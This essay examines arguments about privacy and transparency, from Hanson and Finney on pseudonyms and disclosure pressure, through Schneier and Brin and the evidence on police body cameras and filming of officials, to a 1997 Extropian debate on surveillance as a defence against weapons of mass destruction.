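Supporters of nyms hoped to solve this with credentials, which would let a nym prove one fact about its owner without revealing the rest. Hanson thought this implausible for anything complicated. An employer who reads "went to a good school" will want to know which school, and the answer makes the applicant easier to identify. *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 1999) lists such credentials, along with space colonies, among dreams of a future in which some part of society depends unusually little on the rest. His objection is much weaker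 for simple facts, since a website checking that a visitor is over eighteen doesn't need a date of birth.

Finney largely came to agree with Hanson. In 2001 he expected online pseudonyms to become common but thought most people would not mind if their friends knew who was behind them. He thought lawsuits over bulletin board posts, and sanctions against users of the music-sharing service Napster, would gently push people towards anonymity. Hanson replied that being identifiable was also becoming more useful because it helps friends find you. Both were partly right, since pseudonyms are ordinary on discussion sites and hundreds of millions of people publish their careers under their own names. In 2008 Finney added that people could benefit from partial anonymity without the full system May proposed, because people who find pornography online no longer have to be seen entering a shop.

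Finney and Hanson also discussed whether a watched physical world could coexist with an unwatched network. Finney (2001), in *George Orwell marries Ayn Rand*, saw an inherent contradiction between them. Governments might extend their control to the network, or untaxed trade online might undermine governments. Hanson called the first possibility a toss-up. Mixes run on machines in buildings that police can enter.

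Hanson thought cameras would reduce some of the dangers May had admitted. An extortionist might send a threat and collect the money anonymously, but would find it much harder to carry out the threat unseen. Finney agreed about most violent crime but listed exceptions, including poisoning, the release of a deadly virus, and attackers who do not mind being caught. He also expected people to be able to make biological products at home from instructions on the internet. Hanson's argument is therefore more reassuring about hired killers than about people with home laboratories.

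### Silence as evidence

Hanson also expected people to disclose facts about themselves voluntarily, because others would draw conclusions from their silence. If most people posted their school grades, he wrote, anyone who did not would seem to have bad ones. Someone who did not post a favourable review of an old acquaintance would seem to have a low opinion of that person. In the extreme case, people might publish every fact about themselves that others could check.

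An invented example shows how strong the pressure can be. Ten graduates have scores of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. An employer judges anyone who reveals a score by that score, and assumes that anyone who stays silent has the silent group's average. Graduates reveal their scores whenever it helps them.

| Round | Scores still hidden | Average of the silent | Who now reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
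| 1 | 10 to 100 | 55 | 60 to 100 |
| 2 | 10 to 50 | 30 | 40 and 50 |
| 3 | 10 to 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 and 20 | 15 | 20 |

Only the graduate with 10 is left, and the employer can work out that score too. Nobody forced the graduates to disclose their scores, yet five of the ten are worse off than when all the scores were secret. A moderate dislike of disclosure does not help much. If revealing a score feels as bad as losing 12 points, seven graduates still reveal theirs, and the employer assumes the remaining three have 20 each.

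The pressure arises only if the employer can check the scores and knows that everyone has one. John Clark had pointed out on the list that good encryption hides even the existence of a secret, and people can't hold someone's silence against them unless they suspect there is something to tell. Disclosure must also benefit the person who discloses. In another 1995 draft, Hanson describes a sealed-bid auction in which bidders may first prove how much they value the item, and finds that none of them gains by doing so if the others stay silent.

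It is harder to prove the absence of bad news than to prove one's grades, but people can waive their privacy and let others look. An honest tenant cannot produce a document proving that they have never had a dispute, but they can invite a landlord to search the records. Once most tenants do this, anyone who refuses looks suspicious. A right to privacy that people can waive may therefore protect them less than it appears to.

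### The hat nobody wants to wear

Hanson's second mechanism can make almost everyone worse off. He imagined a society in which most people wear hats because others expect it, and the few who refuse tend to be "nut cases" whom people avoid for other reasons. A sensible person who dislikes hats has a good reason to wear one anyway, because others might take a hatless person for a nut case. Since everyone else reasons the same way, the custom can last even if most people privately think it is stupid. Hanson suspected that business suits might be a real example.

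If half the population took off their hats on the same morning, a bare head would no longer mean anything, but nobody gains by going first. Cameras make this worse, because someone who could once go bareheaded on a quiet street is now recorded doing it. People who think hats are stupid may also be afraid to say so publicly, so they never learn how many others agree.

Hanson thought such traps were less likely where many smart, attractive people enjoyed defying convention, because a bare head would then also be a sign of good company. He also suggested finding better ways to identify the "nut cases" directly, so that people would not have to judge by hats. This would free sensible dissenters by exposing other people, and it assumes that the public is right about whom to avoid.

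Both mechanisms can work without a tyrant or even a government, and watching the police would do nothing to stop either. Hanson accepted that openness might be "an incredible boon to humanity", and said that secrets were the main cause of economic inefficiency and social injustice. But he expected most people to lose a great deal of privacy anyway, so he worried more about losing the rest than about missing the benefits of further openness.

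Hanson advised making small changes that leave room for experiment. He opposed crude bans on collecting information, which he thought would be hard to enforce, and preferred to let people protect themselves. He wanted to remove the rules against private encryption, allow cars with dark windows and no licence plates, and let owners of private spaces set their own rules on recording. He also suggested mixes for parcels, so that nobody could see who had sent what to whom. He did not think the police would lose much if encryption defeated wiretaps, on which they had spent only $52 million in 1993. Cars without plates would be bad for anyone hit by one, but most of his other suggestions would be easy to reverse if they went wrong.

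### McCluskey on majorities and uploaded minds

Peter McCluskey's review of the published book considered who would suffer most from Hanson's mechanisms. He first questioned how much openness would achieve against the powerful, since most of the corruption he knew of was already public. Anyone can find out, for example, that sugar companies give money to politicians, who limit sugar imports. The policy survives because it costs each shopper too little to affect their vote, while people in the sugar business gain enough to vote on it. More cameras would not change this, though they might catch politicians taking bribes.

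McCluskey thought that novelists, including Brin, tended to look for villains and overlook harm that millions of people do openly. He worried more about people whom a majority might come to hate, and only a transhumanist would have chosen some of his examples. In one, researchers create a program that they believe deserves human rights, but workers who fear its competition boycott any business that employs it. McCluskey thought the program would be safer if it could trade anonymously. In another, he has been frozen after death, and somebody converts the information in his brain into software. He could not be confident that people would tolerate the copy if it was not quite identical to the original.

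This was a personal matter for some Extropians. Hanson had also arranged to have himself frozen, and put his chance of living for thousands of subjective years at more than five per cent. An uploaded mind would avoid some of the virtual-reality doctor's problems, since it would have no face or walk for street cameras to record. But it would still have a past, and old friends might recognise its sense of humour. It would also need to run on a computer, which its enemies could find and switch off.

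Brin had answered the general worry on pages 256 and 257 of his book, writing that fear of the mob belonged to other times and places and that modern Americans grew up amid "waves of pro-eccentricity propaganda". Even if that were untrue, he argued, mutual transparency would still be justified, because "there is no greater weapon against the intolerant than exposing their peccadiloes."

McCluskey agreed that tolerance had become normal, at least in most of the English-speaking world. But he replied that exposure protects people only when everyone has eccentricities of roughly equal importance. It works well against a hypocrite, such as a politician who campaigns against gay people and secretly has a boyfriend, but not against a respectable bigot with little to hide.

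In *Privacy in a Transparent Society*, the philosopher G. Randolph Mayes later defended a position closer to Brin's. He claimed that transparency in all directions could make a society more tolerant of harmless diversity and more moderate in its punishments, if people administered it properly. That condition is hard to meet when the people in charge answer to an intolerant majority. Finney had feared in 1998 that these technologies might bring a "dictatorship of the majority" that would force everyone to live by conventional morality. Brin's best example, the growing acceptance of gay people, involved millions of people with families and friends in every town. The first uploaded mind would not have millions of others like it, and might not survive long enough for its neighbours to get used to it.

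## Does watching officials restrain them? Schneier's objection and the evidence

In 1999, Peter Trei told the cypherpunks that a government with a monopoly on force could rule people even if they could see everything it did. Bruce Schneier made a related objection to a much larger audience in his essay *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, which *Wired* published on 6 March 2008. Brin replied in the same magazine within days. Both men thought that cameras pointed at officials make them behave better. Researchers have since tested a version of that idea on thousands of police officers, with disappointing results.

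### An officer asks for identification

Schneier asked his readers to imagine that a police officer stops them and demands identification. With a name, the officer can search police databases, open a record, or put the person on a secret terrorist watch list. The person can ask for the officer's identification in return, but has no database to search and no watch list to add him to. Both have disclosed the same information, but only the officer has gained much from it. Similarly, a patient whose doctor tells them to undress gains nothing by asking the doctor to undress first.

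Schneier suggested treating a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a citizen has a power of 1, an officer has a power of 2, and each learns ten facts about the other. The facts are worth 10 to the citizen and 100 to the officer, so the officer comes out 90 ahead. The officer would be 100 ahead if only he learned anything, and the citizen would be 10 ahead if only she did.

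So even on Schneier's own model, mutual transparency is slightly better than Brin's first city, where only the police can watch. It is much worse than what Schneier wanted, which was for citizens to watch officials and keep their own privacy. He thought forcing openness on government generally reduces the gap in power, while forcing it on ordinary people widens it. Robin Hanson had reached a similar position ten years earlier by a different argument.

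Karellen, a reader of Schneier's blog, took the example further, pointing out that in a transparent society the citizen could look up every search the officer had made and check for a pattern of abuse. Karellen said there would be no secret watch list either. An anonymous reader answered that the officer and his friends could keep one on paper. Karellen thought this risk tolerable because a paper list can't spread widely or stay up to date. Another reader, NickM, added that even if the finished system were fair, each step towards it would shift power to somebody.

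### What Brin's reply takes for granted

Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* accepted that power multiplies the value of information, but said it also multiplies the value of secrets, so the powerful would gain most if everyone could hide. His remedy was to set elites against each other, as when regulators confront tycoons or trial lawyers sue corporations. He added that citizens can increase their own power by pooling their influence in campaigning organisations. He also questioned exposing only the powerful, because someone would have to define who counts as powerful, and he expected elites to write that definition and then exploit every exception to it.

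Schneier had ended his objection with a case that both sides could claim. In 2005 New York police arrested seventeen-year-old Erik Crespo over a shooting in an elevator, and he secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective, Christopher Perino, later denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and Perino was charged with perjury. Brin said that by praising such recordings Schneier had come round to a transparent society. Schneier had not quite done so, since he wanted suspects to be able to record detectives but did not want everyone to record everyone.

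Crespo's recording was valuable because other officials acted on it. Without a court willing to hear it and a prosecutor willing to charge a detective, he would have spent fifteen years in prison despite having the recording. Schneier's officer seems invincible partly because nobody in the example has authority over him. Brin assumed that somebody usually does, and that judges, journalists or campaigners will take the citizen's side often enough to matter. He said less about elections, although they are the last resort when the courts and the press fail. McCluskey had already noted that voters tolerate influence-buying they know all about. Schneier's programme needs the same institutions, because citizens can't keep a camera in an interrogation room unless the law requires one.

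Brin wrote in 2008 that police arrested someone for recording them almost every month, and that judges threw out the arrests "every time". But in *Court Rulings Could Chill Video Recording Of Police*, Karp (2021) reported two decisions from that spring in which courts sided with the police. A federal appeals court held that Denver officers were immune from a lawsuit by a man who said they had detained him and searched his tablet after he filmed an arrest. A Florida court found that police were justified in arresting a mother who was recording her son's arrest.

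Several experts told Karp that these rulings were outliers, and the law has mostly favoured Brin's position. The Tenth Circuit, which had protected the Denver officers, later ruled for a journalist named Irizarry after an officer stood in front of his camera and shone a flashlight into the lens. EFF, a digital rights group, counted the Tenth Circuit as the seventh federal appeals court to recognise a right to record police on duty. Reason (2026) found that every federal appeals court that had directly addressed the question had upheld the right. The authorities may still impose reasonable restrictions on the time, place and manner of recording (Rose 2024, *Codifying the Right to Record Police*).

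### Police who wear cameras

A right to record officials helps Brin's argument only if recording changes how they behave. The best experiments on this involve police body cameras.

In the first trial, the cameras appeared very effective. *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2014) describes a year-long experiment with the police in Rialto, California, where Farrar served. Officers wore cameras on 489 randomly assigned shifts and went without them on the other 499. They used force 8 times on camera shifts and 17 times on the others. Complaints from the public fell from 24 in the year before the trial to 3 during it.

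Both results are weaker than they look. With only 25 incidents, chance could account for the difference in force. The estimated rate of force without cameras was about twice the rate with them, but the margin of error ran from slightly below the rate with cameras to nearly five times it. The drop in complaints was from one year to the next, and two of the three complaints during the trial came from shifts with cameras. Force also fell on the shifts without cameras, from about 65 incidents a year across the department to 17 on those shifts alone. Ariel and colleagues suggested that officers learned restraint on camera shifts and kept it on the others, since the same 54 officers worked both. That is possible, but something else may have changed in Rialto that year, and the trial had no second town for comparison.

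Washington, DC, ran a much larger trial and assigned cameras to officers instead of shifts. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) followed 2,224 officers for at least seven months, 1,189 of whom received cameras. Officers mostly followed their assignments. Those with cameras uploaded about 663 videos a year each, by the corrected count in *Errata on Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019)*, compared with 14 for those without.

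The cameras made no detectable difference to uses of force or complaints. They increased recorded uses of force by an estimated 74 per 1,000 officers a year, with a standard error of 87, so the true effect could plausibly range from about 100 fewer incidents to about 245 more. Complaints rose by 57 per 1,000 officers, with a standard error of 41, which is also compatible with no change. Two of the three researchers had posts in the city government, which had just spent money on the cameras, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

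Officers without cameras may have behaved better because colleagues beside them were filming. About a third of calls involved officers from both groups. But if everyone had improved together, force and complaints should have fallen across the department when the cameras arrived, and neither changed. A harder problem is that the figures on force came from officers' own reports. If cameras made officers use less force but report more of it, the two changes could cancel out. Yokum and colleagues thought this implausible but had no data to rule it out.

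Reviews that combine many studies find effects between those in Rialto and Washington. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020) pooled 30 studies, most of them American, in *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*. Complaints fell by 16.6 per cent, with a margin of error from a 30 per cent fall to a fall of less than 1 per cent. Use of force fell by 6.8 per cent, but the margin ran from a 19.5 per cent fall to a 7.9 per cent rise. Nobody knows whether complaints fell because officers were more polite or because people with real or invented grievances decided not to complain. A later pooled estimate put the reduction in force at 9.6 per cent, but the Council on Criminal Justice traced most of that to one study with a large effect.

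The most recent review, *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025), covers reforms of every kind. It combined 18 American studies, ten of them on cameras, and estimated that force fell by 11 per cent and complaints by 18 per cent, though neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. The average reduction was 31 per cent in the two studies where officers or departments had volunteered, and close to nothing in the ten where they had no choice. Those groups are too small to prove a difference. If it is real, reforms may do little to restrain the officers who most need watching, because they are unlikely to volunteer.

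### Whose footage is it?

Body cameras are a better test of Brin's first city than of his second. The camera points away from the officer and towards the citizen. The department decides when the officer must switch it on, though in practice he often has some discretion. This arrangement comes close to the one-way monitoring that Hal Finney warned about in 1998. Lum and colleagues found signs that force fell more where departments left officers little choice about recording. They also found that officers tend to like the cameras once they have them, mainly as protection against false complaints and one-sided clips from other people's phones.

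In Brin's second city, anyone could have watched the Washington footage, and people would have watched the officers' supervisors too. The trial cannot show how officers would behave under those conditions. But Brin also relied on the simpler idea that people restrain themselves whenever they know a camera is recording, and the trial does weaken that idea. An officer who expects only his own department to see the footage may reasonably conclude that he has little to fear from it.

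Outside pressure can at least change the rules. In June 2026 an Australian television investigation broadcast first-hand accounts of excessive force by police in New South Wales. Cain (2026) reports in *Do body cameras change police behaviour?* that the state's police then promised to make recording mandatory whenever officers use force or a police power. Brin predicts this kind of pressure from rival institutions in his reply to Schneier, but the police will still hold the recordings.

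### Sousveillance with a phone

Steve Mann, a pioneer of wearable computers, coined the word sousveillance for ordinary people recording those in authority. This is much closer to what Brin wanted than body cameras are. But in an email that Declan McCullagh circulated as *David Brin on transparency, sousveillance and reciprocal accountability* (2005), Brin admitted that the sousveillance movement "kind of creeps me out", though he still preferred it to a world where everyone was blind.

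Most people can now film officials with their phones. Grossman (2008), reporting on a conference panel about Brin's book, noted that Ontario was spending millions on security cameras for buses and trains that already carried a dozen or more passengers with camera phones at any hour. Occupy Wall Street protesters filmed police using force on other protesters, and chanted "The whole world is watching!" Brucato writes in *Standing By Police Violence* that they treated watching as a way of intervening.

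It is hard to test whether filming by passers-by restrains police, because researchers cannot randomly decide which arrests get filmed. Body cameras had no effect in the Washington trial, and Yokum and colleagues wondered whether this was because phones and security cameras had already improved behaviour as much as any camera could. They checked uses of force at night, when fewer other cameras are around, and again found no effect from body cameras. This is weak evidence against that explanation, but it does not measure the effect of the phones themselves.

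Bystanders' videos have changed what happens after officials use force. Brin forecast in 1996 that such recordings would become common, and called them "rodneykings" after Rodney King, the driver whom Los Angeles police beat in 1991. The video of George Floyd's death in 2020 led to protests across the United States and helped to convict a police officer of murder. In January 2026 federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, who had been carrying a gun. According to Reason's account of the evidence, the agents did not see the gun until they had tackled him, and they took it from him before the shooting started. Without video, the public would have had to choose between the agents' account and the witnesses'.

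In Floyd's case, bystanders filmed openly and the officer did not stop. A recording can therefore bring an official to account without restraining him at the time. It may still restrain other officers, who have seen a colleague go to prison, but the famous cases cannot show this, because footage does not become famous when the camera prevents the violence.

Film also persuades people less reliably than Brin hoped. Sommers, in *Will Putting Cameras on Police Reduce Polarization?*, showed mock jurors real police footage and found that their existing attitudes to the police influenced what they thought had happened. Video was not clearly better than testimony at overcoming those attitudes. Pyo, Marteache and Maxfield (2023), in *Experiment on camera perspective bias in videos of police-citizen encounters*, had actors stage a traffic stop and filmed it from the positions of the officer, the driver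 and a bystander. The 830 viewers, who each saw one version, judged the officer much the same from all three positions, but those who already thought the police legitimate judged him more favourably.

Those results partly answer Dale Carrico, who wanted to know whose cameras had filmed an event before trusting the footage. For a routine stop, who watches the footage seems to matter more than the camera angle. A struggle would be a harder test, because an officer's chest camera may show only a jacket while a bystander across the road sees a gun.

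### When officials watch the watchers

A lawsuit in Maine closely parallels Schneier's example of the watch list. In January 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) sent teams of agents to the state, and local people observed and filmed them. Four of the observers sued. *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed on 2 October, alleges that agents routinely collected images of observers' faces and number plates. The plaintiffs also allege that one agent telephoned Carlyn Williams to warn that she could end up on a domestic terrorism watchlist, that he then entered her in an investigative database, and that border officers later detained her and her spouse because of the record.

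The observers also say that agents tried to intimidate them by driving to their homes. When one team reported what it was doing, the operation's command centre allegedly answered, "Take em home."

This is the plaintiffs' account. Earlier in the year the government had told the court that the threats were empty, came from a few officers and were contrary to policy. The judge refused emergency relief because he could not tell whether a policy or a few agents were responsible. The plaintiffs themselves report that a senior official had generally told agents to let the public exercise their rights. But the department's witness later testified that agents may lead observers home, and that threatening a terrorist designation could be an appropriate technique.

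If the plaintiffs are right, both sides filmed each other, but only the government could use an image of someone's face to delay them at the border. Karellen's answer to Schneier was that citizens would be able to inspect such records. In Maine they had to sue to see them, and after nine months they had seen only part of the material. The lawsuit did force the government to hand over messages and let lawyers question its agents, which is the kind of accountability Brin described, but it was too slow to protect anyone during the operation.

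The dispute extends well beyond Maine:

- Common Cause, a campaigning group, sued several federal agencies in September 2026 over what it calls illegal surveillance and intimidation of peaceful observers around the country, as Joffe-Block (2026), in *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country*, reported.
- The American Civil Liberties Union and the MacArthur Justice Center sued for government documents about retaliation against people who film agents, according to Law360's *ACLU Demands DHS Info On Filming Feds' Retaliation Policies*.
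- In Chicago, an agent allegedly pointed a long gun at a woman who was filming an arrest, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicagoan confronted by agents for filming immigration arrest* (2026).
- Press photographers and civil liberties groups asked a federal appeals court to strike down a restriction on drone flights that, they argued, had made it a crime to record immigration agents from the air. Cope (2026) set out their case for EFF.

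Prosecutors won stalking convictions against two women who livestreamed themselves following an off-duty ICE officer to his house. Law360's *Constitution Shields Livestreamed ICE Agent Chase, Attys Say* reported that their lawyers were trying to have the convictions overturned. Brin wanted homes to stay private, and the good reasons for protecting an officer's home also apply to an observer's. Yet the Maine plaintiffs say that no agent was disciplined for going to observers' homes.

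### Do watched people avoid lawful things?

Two of the four Maine plaintiffs say they have stopped observing altogether, and the others have cut back or taken precautions. This kind of reaction is a problem for Brin's proposal, because mutual transparency needs people who are willing to watch. But people who sue are not a fair sample of observers, so we can't tell from these four how common the reaction is.

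The legal scholar Jon Penney used Wikipedia to measure the effect of surveillance on a larger scale. His 2016 study compared monthly views of 48 articles on subjects related to terrorism before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic American intelligence agencies were collecting. Reading these articles is lawful. Views had been rising, but they dropped abruptly after the disclosures and then kept declining. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 offers another explanation, since it had probably sent people to these articles and some decline was to be expected as interest faded. Penney also looked at articles on less sensitive subjects, and the comparison makes a general fall in Wikipedia's traffic an unlikely cause. But this was not an experiment in which readers were randomly chosen to be told about surveillance.

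Body cameras seem to have had no comparable effect on people who need the police. Some officers and community leaders had feared that victims would stop reporting crimes if the responding officer wore a camera. Lum and colleagues found that calls to the police rose by 2.6 per cent, with a margin of error running from a 3.0 per cent fall to an 8.6 per cent rise, which rules out a large average decline. But most citizens in the studies they reviewed could not remember whether the officer had worn a camera, and those who didn't notice the cameras would not have been frightened by them.

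The two findings may differ because a burglary victim has little to hide and wants help, while someone reading about car bombs may worry about how it looks to a stranger. Wikipedia's readers also could not see who was looking at them, so their caution is evidence about Brin's first city. Brin would expect them to relax if they could watch the analysts, but the Maine observers could see the agents and were not reassured.

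### Which of Brin's claims survive

Brin was right that cheap cameras would let citizens expose officials, and largely right that American courts would protect the people holding them. He exaggerated in saying "every time," and he didn't account for officials who threaten people without arresting them. When an official makes a threat in a phone call about a watchlist, there is no arrest for a judge to throw out.

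The evidence is weaker for Brin's expectation that people behave better once they know that others can see them. For police wearing their own department's cameras, the average improvement is small and may be zero. Brin was also confident that institutions would develop to make use of what people saw, but at the 2008 panel Daniel Weitzner, who agreed with him that society needed mechanisms of accountability, said that none had developed in the ten years since the book.

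Nobody has tested Brin's central claim, that officials would restrain themselves if the public could watch them and their superiors at work. A city could test it much as Washington tested body cameras. It could choose police districts at random, publish their footage and the logs of every database search, with victims' faces hidden, and compare complaints and injuries with those in the other districts. Hospital records would measure force better than the officers' own reports. The obstacle, which John Clark pointed out in 1996, is that the police would have to agree to it.

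## Monitoring as a defence against weapons anyone could build, 1997 and 1998

Brin wanted cameras in police stations because officials can abuse their power. In August 1997 the Extropians discussed a different danger, that a private citizen might one day be able to kill millions of people. Cameras in police stations would do nothing to reduce that danger.

Nick Bostrom, then a philosophy student at the London School of Economics, started the discussion on 18 August with *Hanson antiproliferation method?* (Bostrom, 1997). He asked how best to deal with the spread of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and said he especially wanted Robin Hanson's opinion. He thought early nanotechnology might be able to destroy all intelligent life on Earth before many people had settled in space. One possible answer was a world government, and he asked whether anybody had a better one.

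### A nuclear weapon for everyone

Bostrom had heard people defend "each one's right to his or her own nuke", and thought the principle absurd. He wrote that each weapon could kill more than a million people and that probably more than one person in a million would use theirs, so everyone would die.

His reasoning fits into a short formula. Let N be the population, p the share of people who would use their weapon, and k the number of people each user kills:

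deaths = N × p × k

Everyone dies when the fraction of people who use the weapon (p) multiplied by the number each user kills (k) equals 1. The world had about 5.9 billion people in 1997. If one in a million had used the weapon, and each had killed a million people, those 5,900 users would have killed all 5.9 billion.

The formula counts some victims twice, because two attackers may choose the same city. If the attackers instead picked targets at random, so that each bomb gave each person a 1 in 5,900 chance of dying, the chance of surviving all 5,900 bombs would be (1 − 1/5,900)^5,900, or about 37 per cent, and about 2.2 billion people would be left. Killing everyone this way would take more than 22 attackers per million. A million deaths is also a high average for one bomb. The Hiroshima bomb killed around 100,000 people, and more than half the world's population in 1997 lived outside cities.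 But Bostrom did not count the fallout and famine that would follow thousands of nuclear explosions.

Police or missile defences might also stop some of the attackers. If they stopped nine out of ten, 590 bombs would still go off. At a million deaths each, those bombs would kill several times as many people as the Second World War did.

Deterrence would lower p, because some people would not use a weapon if they expected to die for it. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, told the list the next day that a threat of retaliation might work if people could trace the weapon to its owner. But he thought any large population would include some people too deranged to care. Will Ware argued that arming everyone could even raise p in *Defense and Deterrence in an Age of Nanotechnology*, an undated discussion with David Blenkinsop and others on a public internet forum about nanotechnology. Deterrence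 had worked between two superpowers that understood each other. Among thousands of small powers, Ware expected some to be suicidal or incompetent and others to misread their rivals, and he thought at least one automatic retaliation system might go off by accident.

So Bostrom's arithmetic does not prove that a right to nuclear weapons would kill everyone, though such a right would still be indefensible because it would probably kill hundreds of millions. The arithmetic is more worrying for weapons that copy themselves. If one engineered plague or one self-copying machine could kill nearly everybody, k would be close to N and a single user would be enough. Bostrom returned to such users in his 2019 paper, calling them the "apocalyptic residual".

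### World government or universal surveillance

Bostrom wanted a reformed United Nations with a force to carry out the rulings of an independent tribunal. Countries would have influence roughly in proportion to their real power, which he suggested measuring by national income. He accepted that this would probably create a bureaucracy that wasted a few billion dollars a year, but thought reducing the risk of annihilation was worth the expense.

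Eric Watt Forste, another subscriber, pointed out that most serious fighting now took place within countries. He cited two violent US police operations as evidence that even a democratic government provokes more disputes than it settles. Bostrom dismissed these as "small potatoes". Forste replied that small potatoes could be deadly too, and imagined terrorists with ten fatal viruses that would spread long before anyone fell ill. He also thought that allocating votes by income would let rich countries rule poor ones and lead to war.

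Forste had the better argument about private weapons. A tribunal that can rule on a border dispute is no help against someone who wants to kill everyone, because that person has no claim for it to judge. A world government might still be useful, because it could enforce the same rules everywhere, so that no country would let weapon makers work there, but it would first have to find them.

Dan Clemmensen had raised that problem less than an hour and a half after Bostrom's first post. He thought governments might be able to control nuclear weapons, which generally need a large technical base that is hard to hide. The only way he could think of to control weapons made with nanotechnology was to use nanotechnology for "invasive" surveillance of the whole population "on an unprecedented scale". He was not sure that even this would help.

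Sandberg was more pessimistic. He had discussed the question with a friend, Erik Möller, a year earlier, and had concluded that a government trying to control nanotechnology would be at a severe disadvantage against disgruntled experts, industrial spies and "nerds in basements" with the right textbooks. It would turn into a growing police state and still never be certain of success. Monitoring who buys the ingredients for a weapon works only while those ingredients are unusual. He said he could easily buy enough ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser that bomb makers also use, to make himself very dangerous, but he doubted that he could get the ingredients for nerve gas as easily, because the authorities watch who buys them.

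A rough calculation supports both men's doubts. Suppose that one person in a million, or about 5,900 people worldwide, would release a weapon capable of killing everyone, and that a monitoring system has the same chance of catching each of them. To have a 99 per cent chance of catching them all, the system's chance of missing each person could be no more than about one in 590,000. Ordinary policing misses far more than that. The task would be easier if such people were much rarer, but even with six in the world, the chance of missing each one could be no more than about one in 600.

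### Shields instead of watchers

Sandberg preferred to prepare for an attack. In a world with nanotechnology, he would invest in "active shields", Drexler's term for defensive machines that would find and destroy hostile ones, much as the immune system does with germs. He would want several, each slightly different from everybody else's, presumably so that no single weapon design could defeat them all. In a world with advanced biotechnology, he would make sure he knew people with good medical knowledge. He admitted this was not ideal.

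A subscriber who signed as Wax drew the opposite conclusion from Bostrom's arithmetic. If one person in a million was a maniac, Wax argued, there would be a million others to build defences against that person. A ban, Wax said, would disarm those defenders and leave the knowledge to criminals and to rulers, who could hide behind shields of their own.

The number of defenders matters only if defending is not too much harder than attacking, and Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it was too much harder. In his post of 25 August, he pointed out that the human immune system is far more sophisticated than a virus, yet people still catch colds and sometimes die of infections. He expected that the average educated person could, given time, break any artificial immune system a human could design.

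The comparison with viruses is fair but inconclusive. Infections have never wiped out humanity, but Yudkowsky put this down to viruses doing better when their hosts survive, and a weapon designer would have no such reason to spare people. Sandberg asked him for "hard calculations", and warned that people overestimate the risk of huge disasters and that fear drives them towards authoritarian solutions. Yudkowsky offered no figures, but asked how long a nanomachine would need to build a nuclear weapon, and said nanotechnology must be at least as destructive as that. This was a poor example, because an assembler would rearrange atoms and could not turn carbon into plutonium. Jeffrey Soreff said on the nanotechnology forum that a shortage of material, more than of information, had kept terrorists from building nuclear bombs.

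Bostrom asked whether anyone had studied the feasibility of active shields. Drexler had told him that a stable world with nanotechnology was possible. Bostrom tended to agree, but feared that civilisation might not be able to reach it safely. He and Damien Sullivan later argued over how much of the planet a shield would have to cover. Bostrom thought it must protect the whole Earth, because self-copying weapons could overrun cities that defended only themselves. He wrote that an island could not hold out against a sea forever. Sullivan replied that the sea would be mindless, while the island would be full of engineers who would keep improving their defences. He also expected early nanomachines to be mostly carbon, so people could burn them.

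If Sullivan was right, people could defend only their own cities, but Bostrom's position implied that somebody would have to put defensive machines everywhere, including in places whose owners did not want them.

### Would one power control it?

By late August the discussion had moved from individuals to governments and laboratories. Hal Finney predicted that friendly and hostile machines would fight in shifting war zones, with fairly stable regions between them. Bostrom answered that this assumed the first power to develop nanotechnology would not gain "world dominion", an assumption he found very dubious.

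Mark Grant parodied him by inventing posts from the same list in parallel universes. In one, a 1937 subscriber warned that the first nuclear power would rule the world, and in another, a 1337 subscriber said the same of gunpowder. Grant argued that no frightening new weapon had ever given anyone world dominion, because other groups soon developed it too and restored the balance of power. He expected defenders to be at work while "the bad guys" built their weapons.

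History mostly supports Grant, though Europeans with guns did conquer much of the world between them. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 and did not take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that gunpowder could not defeat an enemy within days, and that nuclear weapons perhaps could have, but their owners had chosen not to try. He said that nanotechnology, unlike either, reproduces, so everyone could have it. He thought three or four nanotechnology powers might be about as stable as the existing nuclear powers. With more than a hundred, he said, "We'd be doomed," because it would be like giving every one of them a nuclear arsenal.

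Grant's examples also have little bearing on Bostrom's original question. A balance of power restrains governments that want to survive, but not a person who wants to die and kill everyone else too. Bostrom set that person aside on 29 August, when he wrote that a "nihilist fanatic" would be dangerous only if nanotechnology became a tool for everyone. He wanted to know what the leading institutions would do with it before then. He said he was making a prediction about world dominion and had "not sided with anyone".

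But he had mentioned one way a single power could deal with the fanatic. Independent people could all live in a virtual reality where they could do no serious harm, while a single entity ruled the physical world. Yudkowsky said he had considered this idea and rejected it because nobody would help a person who announced such a plan. Yudkowsky did expect a single entity or a small group to control nanotechnology, though. He compared free access to it with giving every human being a set of launch buttons for the world's nuclear weapons. If the controllers were benevolent and libertarian, they would hand out machines that could cure disease but not build weapons. He suggested that nanotechnology might also supply a perfect lie detector for guarding against abuse by the controllers.

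At the end of August Bostrom said he planned to write a paper on nanotechnology and strategy that would draw on the thread. By then the participants had stated the problem well but had said almost nothing about how a monitoring system would work.

### Auditing the basement

Blenkinsop went further in the forum discussion with Ware. He had read Brin's statements that nothing would save privacy, and proposed using its loss to find weapons before anyone could use them. He argued that a shield might stop self-copying machines, but could not stop a nuclear bomb in a basement unless it could recognise bombs and spied almost everywhere. He wanted everyone to accept regular "home auditing". The audit would record what was in a house, down to the bricks in its walls, but not the family singing around the piano. Anyone could see the results online. He did not trust machines to judge what they found,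 so neighbours would look for anything suspicious and tell the authorities.

Ware thought this might work, but only if the surveillance could detect every attempt. Tiny spying machines might not get everywhere, might not distinguish weapons work from lawful manufacturing, or might fail to recognise a new kind of weapon. The forum's moderator, who signed as JoSH, made the more basic objection that if spying machines were unstoppable, killing machines would be too, so people would have good reason to keep both out. He added that anyone who tried to control everything everywhere would look like a conqueror, and that many people would attack them.

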